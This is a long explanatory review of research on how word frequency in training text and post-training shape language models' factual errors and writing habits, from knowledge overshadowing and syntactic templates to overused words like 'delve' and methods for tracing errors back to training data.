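Just before a model produces a token, its computation ends in a long list of numbers called the final state, h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, w, and the model scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

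score(token) = h · w(token)

The model outputs the token with the highest score. Ruscio and Thompson used 500 factual questions to study the first token of each answer in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

They first checked whether the right answer appeared earlier in the computation. In 23% to 42% of the failures, depending on the model, they could decode its first token from the middle layers more strongly than the first tokens of up to eight similar answers. Two other decoding methods gave broadly similar rates but often picked out different questions, and only 10% to 16% of failures met the test under all three methods. So a model can contain information about the right answer and still give a different one, much as models missed TrapQA questions when they had learned both facts, but the number of failures that fit this description depends on the decoding method.

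Next, they looked for a direction in the final state that raises the scores of common tokens. They weighted each token's list by how much more or less frequent than average the token was in a sample of Wikipedia text, added up the lists, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, r, which they removed from the final state:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

Suppose a wrong answer scores 15, the right one scores 12, and the frequency direction accounts for 1 point of the difference. Removing that direction reduces the gap from 3 points to 2, so the wrong answer still scores higher.

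Removing the frequency direction moved the models' choices towards rarer tokens but recovered the right first token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random edit of the same size. In five newer Qwen3 models, removing it worked no better than a random edit.

If a general preference for common tokens were the main cause, removing it should have corrected many more answers. Ruscio and Thompson found that the models' average final state favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures, and that this average tended to favour common tokens. But they compared the right answer with the highest-scoring wrong token, and that token is likely to have an advantage in most parts of its score.

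By contrast, strengthening the right answer's signal to the level typical of correct answers recovered the correct first token in 83% to 92% of cases in the eight original models. The full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of cases. The researchers also had to know the right answer to make the edit, so it isn't a remedy.

For some facts, a model answered correctly with one prompt format but not another, even though the answer was equally common. Ruscio and Thompson copied the model's internal state from the successful prompt into the failed one, about three quarters of the way through the computation. This recovered the first token of the correct answer in 56% to 89% of cases, while copying from a different question recovered it in at most 12%. The samples were small, with 18 to 45 pairs per model, but the results show that the answer's overall frequency can't fully explain the failures.

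The experiment is weaker evidence against other effects of frequency. The direction it removed represents how common a token is in general, not how often text connects that token with the subject of the question. "Paris" gets the same general advantage in every question about birthplaces, but a frequent association between Paris and a particular writer matters only in questions about that writer. Frequency may also have influenced earlier layers, and editing the final state can't undo that influence.

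### When a common association hides a rarer one

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what they call knowledge overshadowing, an error in which a common association suppresses a rarer one that shares part of its wording. When they asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea, it answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer". Similarly, a Qwen model gave Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning.

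To control frequency exactly, they trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. Each common sequence and its rare counterpart shared most of their tokens but differed in one part, which determined the answer. The common type appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the rare type. They then measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that answer when it was correct:

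R = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

An R of 0 means that the model never makes this mistake, and an R of 1 means that it gives the common answer equally often to both prompts, as if it had ignored the part that differs. R rose linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so moving from 5:1 to 10:1 raised R about as much as moving from 50:1 to 100:1. R also rose when the shared part of the prompt was longer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but answered 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead".

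This is stronger evidence that frequency causes errors than any of the correlations above, because the researchers set the frequencies themselves and every training example was correct. The examples from GPT-4o and Qwen only illustrate the idea, because nobody outside the companies can count the associations in those models' training text. Zhang and colleagues also examined OLMo, whose training text is public, and found that more frequent knowledge tended to overshadow less frequent knowledge in that model too.

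They also report that larger models overshadow more. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tracked models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout training and found that overshadowing first rose, often to nearly 100%, and then fell. Larger models reached the peak sooner but recovered faster, so whether a larger model looks worse depends on when in training researchers measure it.

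Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall through the training loss. Suppose 25 common prompts share an answer and one rare prompt has a different one. A model that always gives the common answer is right 25 times out of 26, so early in training it reduces the loss most by learning the shared wording and ignoring the exception. Once the model has learned the common cases, they contribute little to the loss. The rare case then makes up a growing share of the remaining loss, and training starts to correct it.

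In their experiments, models also recovered faster when the frequency ratio was higher. This may not contradict the idea that more popular knowledge is harder to overcome, because they kept the dataset size fixed. A higher ratio therefore left fewer different rare cases to learn. With more training data, and so more rare cases, recovery took longer. The models were also trained on the same examples in every pass through the data. A rare fact in real pretraining text may appear only a few times, which gives a model much less opportunity to correct the error.

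## Why does model-written prose repeat the same constructions?

Common wording in the training text can affect a model's style as well as its factual accuracy. Repetitive prose is harder to judge than a factual error such as a wrong birthplace, because no single wording is correct and a common construction is often a good choice. Researchers therefore compare how often models and people use a construction in the same kind of writing. Models use some constructions far more often than people do, and some of the wording they favour is rare in human text. Frequency in the training text can't fully explain this, because it would lead a model to use each construction about as often as it appears in that text.

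### Finding repeated sentence patterns

The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" use different words but share a syntactic template. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) measured repetition by counting such templates. A year later, researchers tested whether a template in a prompt can change the model's answer.

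They ran a part-of-speech tagger over all the texts from one source, such as 500 film summaries by one model, and kept the 100 most frequent tag sequences as that source's templates. Most of their results use sequences of six tags. One of OLMo-7B's templates was verb, determiner, adjective, conjunction, adjective, noun, which occurred 103 times in its 500 film summaries.

The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Take four short reviews:

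- It is a tense and clever thriller.
- It is a warm and funny drama.
- This is a slow and lovely film.
- Nobody laughed.

If OLMo's template is the only one that counts, three of the four reviews contain it, and the template rate is 75%.

A second measure doesn't need a list of templates. It relies on file compression, which saves space by storing a repeated passage once and pointing back to it:

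compression ratio = size of the tag sequence / size after compression

Suppose each tag and each pointer takes one unit of space. Three copies of a six-tag sequence take 18 units before compression and 8 afterwards (six tags and two pointers), so the ratio is 2.25. Eighteen tags with no repetition would have a ratio of 1, so a higher ratio means more repetitive structure.

Shaib and colleagues compared summaries by models and people. These are some of the results:

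| | Film summaries with a template | Templates per 100 words | News summaries with a template | Templates per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.4% | 4.0 | 36.0% | 1.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 97.0% | 4.1 | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 4.1 | 91.0% | 2.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 99.2% | 15.1 | 83.2% | 2.4 |

The template rates exaggerate the difference between model and human writing, because a longer text is more likely to contain a template. The full human-written news articles, for example, had a template rate of 98.4%. Per word, OLMo and GPT-4o used only slightly more templates than people did in film summaries, and about twice as many in news. In medical reviews, a formulaic genre, seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than people did.

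The compression ratio is better evidence that the models were more repetitive. In all three genres, every model's summaries had a higher ratio than both the human summaries and the original documents. For film summaries, the ratio was 5.31 for people and between 6.11 and 6.87 for the models.

### Where do the templates come from?

OLMo's developers released its training text, so Shaib and colleagues could search it. They listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a sample of 10 billion tokens. According to their abstract, 76% of the templates in model text were in the pretraining data, compared with 35% for human-written text. The detailed results give 75% and 34%, but describe the second figure as the share of randomly chosen non-template sequences found in the pretraining data.

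Templates are a source's most frequent sequences, so many of them would appear on a list of frequent English sequences whoever wrote the text. Random sequences are usually rarer, so fewer of them would appear. The result shows that most of OLMo's templates didn't originate in post-training, but it doesn't explain why the model would use them more than people do.

The patterns also appeared early in pretraining. Shaib and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 200 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 200 tokens. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, perplexity was about 200 for text that matched templates and 500 for other text.

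In another test, researchers gave OLMo the first 50 tokens of passages that occurred often in its training text. Its continuation matched the original word for word for 5.3% of the passages and had the same sequence of parts of speech for 6.4%. In the cases where only the parts of speech matched, the model kept the passage's structure but changed words. In a film review, for example, "shy, redundant" became "timid, recursive".

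Choosing words more randomly hardly reduced the repetition in summaries. Software can either always pick the most likely next token or choose randomly among several likely ones. OLMo's film summaries had a template rate of 97.0% with the first method and between 95.8% and 97.8% across nine versions of the second. Rates so close to 100% could hide a small improvement, but the compression ratio also stayed at 6.14 or higher, well above the human figure. When OLMo wrote without a prompt, random choice lowered the template rate from 100% to between 71% and 77%. That drop is weaker evidence of an improvement because a model that always picks the most likely token from the same starting point writes the same text every time.

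### How post-training changes the style

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared base models with post-trained versions. They took thousands of human texts, from academic articles to film scripts, and split a passage from each into two parts of about 500 words. Six models continued the first part, and the researchers compared each continuation with the real second part by counting 66 features of vocabulary, grammar and rhetoric.

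The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. The post-trained versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, differed much more from people. GPT-4o used present participle clauses 5.3 times as often as people did, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often, and passives that don't name who acted about half as often. Larger models were no closer to human rates than smaller ones.

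Their vocabulary changed in the same way. GPT-4o used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts and 155 times as often as people did. The base models' word choice was closer to people's, so Reinhart and colleagues conclude that post-training introduced the bias. The next section covers the origin of another overused word, "delve".

Comparing the two versions of Llama gives stronger evidence about the cause than comparing finished assistants with people, because both versions had the same pretraining. It doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible. The task may also have contributed, since a base model continues a passage directly, while an assistant responds to a request to continue it.

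Both studies can be right. A model learns constructions during pretraining, and post-training changes how often it uses them. Post-training can therefore cause a model to overuse a construction it learned in pretraining.

Newer tests found some of the same patterns. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models used more participle clauses and more nouns like "development" than people did in every kind of writing tested, except for Qwen models writing stories.

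### "Not X but Y"

One habit that many readers now associate with chatbots is to deny one description in order to assert a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Classical rhetoric has a name for correcting oneself in this way, epanorthosis. In July 2026, Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, measured how often three sizes of Claude used "not X but Y" and close variants in different genres. The measure is an index:

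index = model's rate in a genre / human rate in the same genre

An index of 1 means that the model uses the construction as often as people do. The rates below are per 10,000 words:

| Genre | People | Claude models | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
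| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

In speeches, the smallest model used the construction at the human rate of 15, while the two larger models overused it, at 37 and 46. The models underused it in informal answers, so a single average across genres would have hidden the difference.

These results are only suggestive. All three models come from one developer, and each genre had only 17 to 28 passages of model text. The p-values for speeches and informal answers were 0.03 and 0.05, both above the threshold of about 0.007 that a standard correction for testing seven genres would set. The human speeches were also old, with Lincoln and Jefferson among the speakers, so some of the difference in that genre may come from the period.

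The counting method also picks up false matches. When Boggia checked the matches from an Italian version by hand, 82% of those in model text were real corrections, but only 17% of those in human text were, because "not" and "but" often mark an ordinary contrast there. Boggia didn't check the English version separately. If the same percentages applied to it, the index would rise from 2.2 to about 11 for speeches and from 0.2 to about 0.8 for informal answers. The apparent underuse in informal answers could therefore come mostly from false matches in the human text.

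Later studies found larger excesses. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that five commercial models used the Mandarin equivalent between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as people. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry comparison in which GPT-6 Astra used a broader group of corrective phrases about 12 times as often as people.

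Peng and colleagues also asked whether each correction was needed. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the CPU without success, but unnecessary if nobody has suggested the CPU or the answer has already ruled it out. Of 307 uses by models, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary and 1.3% were faulty. Of 33 human uses, 33.3% were unnecessary, though the small sample makes the comparison uncertain. An AI model assigned the labels, and the researchers audited them.

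### Do evaluators reward the construction?

Boggia suspects that post-training on human preferences is the main cause, because people may prefer answers that sound confident. This was a guess, since Boggia had no base models to compare. Peng and colleagues tested a similar idea using reward models, which score answers during post-training. They changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", which keeps the information the same.

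Even where the correction was unnecessary, three of the five reward models chose the original order in 68% to 77% of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reverse. In open models, training on example answers and training on preferences both tended to make the construction more common.

Zamaraeva and colleagues studied "rather than", which is easier to count reliably because its wording is fixed. It appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in computational linguistics papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in those from 2026. The rate was even higher in papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts. Two of the researchers judged whether individual uses were annoying, without knowing their source. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about one in ten of the 2026 uses, though they seldom agreed on which ones.

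The cause may lie in how developers collect preferences. A rater usually compares two answers to one prompt. A single "rather than" can make an answer seem more precise, so the rater prefers it. The phrase becomes tiresome when it recurs across many answers, but no rater sees all of them. Raters for open preference datasets did favour the phrase, and open reward models scored it higher, but this explanation is still a conjecture for commercial models.

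### Reducing it

Boggia tried several ways to reduce "not X but Y" phrasing in Italian text. The simplest was one line in the prompt asking for affirmative sentences without it. That line reduced the phrasing from 39.6 to 10.9 uses per 10,000 words in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argumentative essays. The drop in promotional text, from 32.3 to 16.8, could have been chance.

Two of these averages are close to the human rates, which Boggia puts at about 14 for speeches and 12 for arguments. But the two larger models stopped using the construction, while the smallest still used it about half as often as before. A model that never uses the construction also leaves out the corrections that readers need.

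The other remedy was an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that developers can train without changing the original model. For each large table of numbers W in the model, training produces two much smaller tables, B and A. The software then uses:

W′ = W + αBA

Boggia first trained an adapter for the open model Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the plain answer in pairs of emphatic and plain answers, but the construction became slightly more common. Training on 797 plain answers alone worked much better, reducing the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. Setting α to 0 switches the adapter off, and setting it to 1 applies it fully.

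A second run tested different values of α:

| α | Speeches | Promotional text | Argumentative essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

No single setting suits every genre. At 0.75, essays match the human rate but speeches contain no corrections. Each figure comes from only 12 texts, so the jump to 96.0 in promotional text may be noise. Boggia read some outputs and found them coherent, but didn't measure whether the adapter changed their meaning.

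### Rare wording in newer models

If models simply preferred common text, their wording should be ordinary. In October 2026, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that newer models overuse some rare wording. They tested nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with five smaller open ones, on essays, and most of them on casual chat and coding too. They then looked for features that psychologists have linked to slower or harder reading:

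| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Nouns stacked together | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| A verb for living things with a lifeless subject | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| A relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" |

All nine recent models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things. Most also put related words further apart, strung more nouns together and, in chat, left out "that" more often. The comparison of rare sequences comes from essays, where the researchers could score models and students against the same text, Wikipedia.

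They also paraphrased each sentence by using a translation model to translate it into Japanese and back. In most cases, the paraphrase of a recent model's sentence had fewer rare word pairs, so a more common wording was available. Translation tends to make any text more ordinary, but sentences from the older Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3 changed little. Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the base model to the assistant to the reasoning model, which again suggests that post-training matters.

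Models can repeat wording that is rare in human text. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a software test was "verified red against the original", presumably meaning that it failed on the old code. It used this wording four times in one conversation, though Clark and colleagues give it as an example of wording absent from their human reference text. Models can also repeat a template while varying the words that fill it. They reuse ordinary phrases too. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large collection of model text and 870 times in the human collection.

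Clark and colleagues propose that training on mathematics and code rewards correct answers regardless of how easy they are to read. If training also penalises long answers, a model may learn to compress its wording. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences and penalised longer ones. They counted both long and short versions of each sentence as correct, such as those with and without an optional "that".

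Without a penalty or anything to keep the model close to its original behaviour, separate training runs produced different preferences. With any penalty, the model chose the shorter version more than 98% of the time in the trained "that" constructions. It also dropped "that" after "sure", which it hadn't been trained on. The preference spread to only one of four unrelated constructions.

This shows that a length penalty can change grammar, but not that one caused the style of commercial models, whose training Clark and colleagues couldn't inspect. A length penalty also can't explain "not X but Y", which takes more words than stating Y alone. Compression may explain some habits, and a preference for emphatic answers may explain others.

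Clark and colleagues didn't test readers, so they don't know how much harder the text is to understand. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) offers mixed evidence. In its comparison, model text had longer and less common words than human text, and a higher predicted reading time per word. But each word was easier to predict from its context, which should speed up reading. A word that is rare in general can still be easy to predict in a particular passage.

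The habits can also change quickly between versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, although the difference was clear in only eight.

### When models polish human writing

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues examined whether different people's writing becomes more alike when they use a model to edit their drafts. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific papers from before ChatGPT's release. They then scored the complexity of the writing in each text and compared how widely the scores varied before and after the rewrites.

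They report that rewriting reduced the variance by 21% to 50%. In their main table, which covers two prompts, the reduction was statistically significant in ten of twelve combinations of model, prompt and type of text. The largest reduction was in Llama's rephrased Reddit stories, where the variance fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045. But when Llama corrected the grammar of scientific papers, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. The rewritten texts mostly kept their meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

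Even light editing by a model can change a text's mix of parts of speech. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when models made only minimal edits, they reduced pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. People revising the same kind of text typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%.

Sourati and colleagues also found that the variety of writing in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts declined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because variety in the abstracts was already falling before the release, and the estimated amount of AI-written text in news didn't significantly predict the later decline there.

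Rewriting also removed some clues about the author. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age group and personality from people's original texts. On the rewritten versions, the classifiers' scores fell by about six percentage points on average but stayed above chance. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary from the journal's publisher, rewriting weakened the link between pronouns and extraversion, but the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism remained.

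## How can an error be traced to the training text?

Comparing a model's prose with human writing can show that the model overuses a phrase, but not where the habit came from. Researchers have four main ways to find out, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a phrase in the training text | How often the model could have learned it | Whether the model would behave differently without it |
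| Following an error through saved copies of the model | When the error appeared | What caused it |
| Comparing a base model with its post-trained version | Whether the behaviour changed after pretraining | Which part of post-training changed it, and how much the base model contributed |
| Retraining with the phrase added or removed | Whether that text causes the behaviour in that model | Whether other models have the same cause |

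### Searching the training text

A training corpus can hold trillions of tokens, so reading through all of it to count one phrase would be too slow. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) presents a search tool that counts a phrase of any length in 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. The tool uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there.

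Suppose the whole corpus is "to be or not to be". Starting at each word and reading to the end gives six strings, which sort like this:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Entries that start with the same phrase are next to each other in the list. To count "to be", the software finds the first and last entries that start with it, numbers 5 and 6, so the count is 2. It finds each of these by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating with the other half. Each search takes about 40 steps, even in a list of a trillion entries.

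To find how often a word follows a phrase, researchers can divide the number of times the phrase appears with that word after it by the number of times the phrase appears in total. This gives a proportion, as in the banana example from the first section. Researchers can calculate it for real text in four open collections that infini-gram covers, including C4.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, use the same kind of index to work backwards from a model's answer to training text with the same wording. Their tool searches the open training text of OLMo models, which for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct comes to 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples. The tool works in five steps:

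1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training text and can't be made any longer, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or unusual. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in one test, keeps 23.
3. Fetch up to ten training documents that contain each stretch.
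4. Merge stretches that overlap and passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by a standard search score that compares their words with those of the prompt and answer.

The search takes about four and a half seconds. In one case, OLMo solved a mathematics competition problem, and the tool found a line of the model's calculation word for word in the post-training data. The model may have memorised that line, or it may have learned the method from many other examples. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents the tool finds as causes of the answer.

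Short matches are weak evidence of copying because ordinary writing is full of them. Infini-gram's developers tested it on human-written passages after removing from the corpus documents that overlapped heavily with those passages. At a typical point in a passage, the previous six tokens still occurred somewhere in the corpus.

Exact search also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind another method on those longer than 15, because every new name breaks the match. Exact search misses sentence patterns repeated with new words for the same reason, so Shaib and colleagues searched OLMo's pretraining data for sequences of parts of speech.

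Other methods, called influence functions, estimate how much each training example affected a particular answer. This is closer to what researchers want to know, but they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

### When the training text is secret

Most leading companies don't release their training text, so researchers have to count words in other collections and assume these are similar to it. They can also test what a model has memorised, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles, but good recall doesn't show how often a text occurred in the training data.

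The word "delve" shows how difficult it is to trace an error to the training text. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) studied 26.7 million abstracts, mostly from biomedical papers, and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024. They identified 21 such words, including "intricate" and "underscores", whose use had jumped for no obvious reason and which ChatGPT-3.5 used more than people did when writing abstracts.

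If ChatGPT copied the word frequencies in its training text, these words should be common there. Juzek and Ward couldn't check the training text, so they counted the words in biomedical abstracts, abstracts from arXiv (a site where researchers share their papers), a collection of mostly news, and Wikipedia. The words were far more frequent in ChatGPT's abstracts than in any of these sources. They therefore found no evidence that the training data was responsible, although they still suspect it plays some part.

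A different set of sources might give a different answer. ChatGPT probably learned from many other kinds of writing, and a word that is rare in news and Wikipedia could be common in some of them. In the cipher tests, C4 similarly didn't correctly predict which of the common shifts GPT-4 would decode best.

Juzek and Ward also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian English, which some of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers may have spoken. They found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any national variety of English. But most of their samples contained only about a million words. At its 2020 rate in biomedical abstracts, "delve" would appear less than once in a sample that size, so the test could detect only a large difference.

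### Following an error through training

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing each one shows when an error appeared. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) did this with a small model based on Meta's OPT design, which they trained on 100 million words. They tested it on the 67 constructions in BLiMP, the grammar benchmark from the second section, using 1,000 sentence pairs for each.

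At every checkpoint, they compared the model's perplexity on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences:

gap = log(total perplexity, grammatical) − log(total perplexity, ungrammatical)

A positive gap means that the model found the grammatical sentences harder to predict, so it leaned the wrong way. Manna and colleagues averaged the gap over the first 30% of checkpoints and again over the last 30%. No construction started right and ended wrong. The rest followed three patterns:

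| Pattern | Constructions | Average step of the change, CUSUM | Average step, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The 24 failures are slightly more than a third of the 67 constructions, although the abstract gives the share as nearly one-third. One of the 24 was no longer a failure by the last five checkpoints.

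The last two columns come from two methods of dating the change. CUSUM splits the series of checkpoints at each possible point and selects the split with the largest difference between the average gap before and after. Suppose the gaps at six checkpoints are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Splitting after the third gives averages of 0.03 and 0.57, a difference of about 0.53. Splitting one checkpoint earlier or later gives a difference of 0.45, so CUSUM dates the change to the third checkpoint. The other method, a software package called ruptures, finds the split that makes the values on each side as uniform as possible, and can also detect changes in how much they vary.

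Manna and colleagues conclude that many correct and incorrect preferences form by about steps 5,000 to 7,000 of a 30,800-step run. The averages support this for the early patterns, but the dates for single constructions are much less certain. For example, for one kind of question, CUSUM places the change at step 350 and ruptures places it at step 9,750.

Manna and colleagues propose that these errors arise because a model first learns which words tend to follow each other and only later learns connections across a whole sentence. If the wrong sentence contains more common word pairs, the model may learn an error that is hard to correct with later training. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but in a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. A model that used only adjacent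 words would have an average perplexity of 1,351 on the grammatical sentence and 96 on the ungrammatical one.

Manna and colleagues judged by hand whether word pairs could explain each result, leaving out constructions with only a slight preference or poorly matched sentences. Among the rest, word pairs favored the right answer for all 30 constructions that the model got right early, and the wrong answer for 12 of the 14 that it got wrong. The pattern is promising, but they made these judgements after sorting the constructions by outcome, and had not yet tested the idea with a word-pair model.

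Comparing checkpoints can't establish the cause of the errors, because every checkpoint was trained on the same text. The errors might also disappear with more training or more data. Huang and colleagues, for instance, found that common associations hid rarer ones at first, but less so as training continued.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward looked for another explanation of "delve" by comparing a base model with its post-trained version, as Reinhart and colleagues did for other features of style. The base version of Llama 2 predicted human abstracts and ChatGPT's abstracts about equally well, while the chat version predicted ChatGPT's better. This suggests that post-training is a cause, but the abstracts differed in more than the 21 words, so other differences may explain the result.

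A follow-up paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), counted words directly in continuations of almost 10,000 biomedical abstracts written by the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the post-trained model's, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. "Radar" also rose from 0.6 to 16.4, but only because several of the abstracts were about radar and the post-trained model stayed on the subject.

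Juzek and Ward think training on human preferences is the most likely cause. Their earlier experiment with 201 people in India was inconclusive, and participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they associated the word with AI. Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words that the post-trained model favoured and one with few. In the 4,039 choices left after exclusions, participants preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

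The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but the reported test compares the average preference with 0% instead of 50%. From the figures they give, 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. This experiment therefore doesn't establish that the preference exists, though even a small preference among raters could have a large effect after training.

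Researchers can also test the idea by examining released training data. Peng and colleagues found that post-training tended to make the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y" more common in five families of open models. They also examined the preference data for two of those families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and found that the preferred answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely, respectively, to contain the construction than the rejected ones.

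This fits the explanation, but most of these open models still used the construction less than people did. Ten of the twelve versions used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, while people used it 0.94 times and commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. The comparison therefore shows an increase during post-training, but it doesn't reproduce the overuse that needs explaining. Peng and colleagues say that only controlled retraining could show which stage or data caused the increase.

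Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can also hide the base model's contribution. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies biases in judgement and decision-making, such as accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable. On one measure of this bias, which runs from −1 to 1, the base versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero. After fine-tuning on different datasets, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The base models may still have contributed to this difference, although the scores make the fine-tuning data look like the only cause.

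Itzhak and colleagues tested that conclusion by training each base model on the other's fine-tuning dataset. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings. Most OLMo versions still had negative scores and most T5 versions still had positive ones, whichever dataset they had trained on. Across 32 biases, models with the same base were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. Another pair of base models gave the same result.

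These biases aren't frequency biases, and the groups overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so their pretraining text may not explain the whole difference. But the experiment shows that a behaviour can barely show in a base model and still depend on that model.

### Retraining with the phrase removed

The most direct test is to change the suspected text, train the model again, and see whether the behaviour changes. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chunky Post-Training* with Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1. Its developers released the data, which includes about 940,000 example questions and answers. Developers assemble such data from separate collections, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular skill. Murray and colleagues argue that a model can also learn accidental features of a chunk, such as its formatting or recurring phrases, and use them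 in the wrong context.

Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to maths problems with "I hope it is correct", especially when the problem had two numbered parts. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in more than 100,000 training examples. When a question had parts labelled "1." and "2.", the phrase appeared in the answer 93% of the time.

The researchers then retrained the model with different numbers of these examples, some with the phrase intact and others with only the phrase deleted. When none of the examples contained the phrase, the model never used it. When the data contained both kinds, how often the model used the phrase depended on the mix, much as the best prediction in the banana example depends on the proportion of green bananas.

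Pretraining alone therefore did not produce this habit. This result is more convincing than a high count or a comparison with the base model because the researchers changed the phrase but kept the questions and solutions. The case is unusually easy, though, because the phrase is fixed, adds nothing to the answer, and is simple to delete.

A second experiment involved a more harmful error. Tülu 3's data includes about 250 questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that correct the mistake. The model learned to reject some true premises too. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained it with fewer false-premise questions, or added true-premise questions with proper answers, it rejected true premises less often. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false premises.

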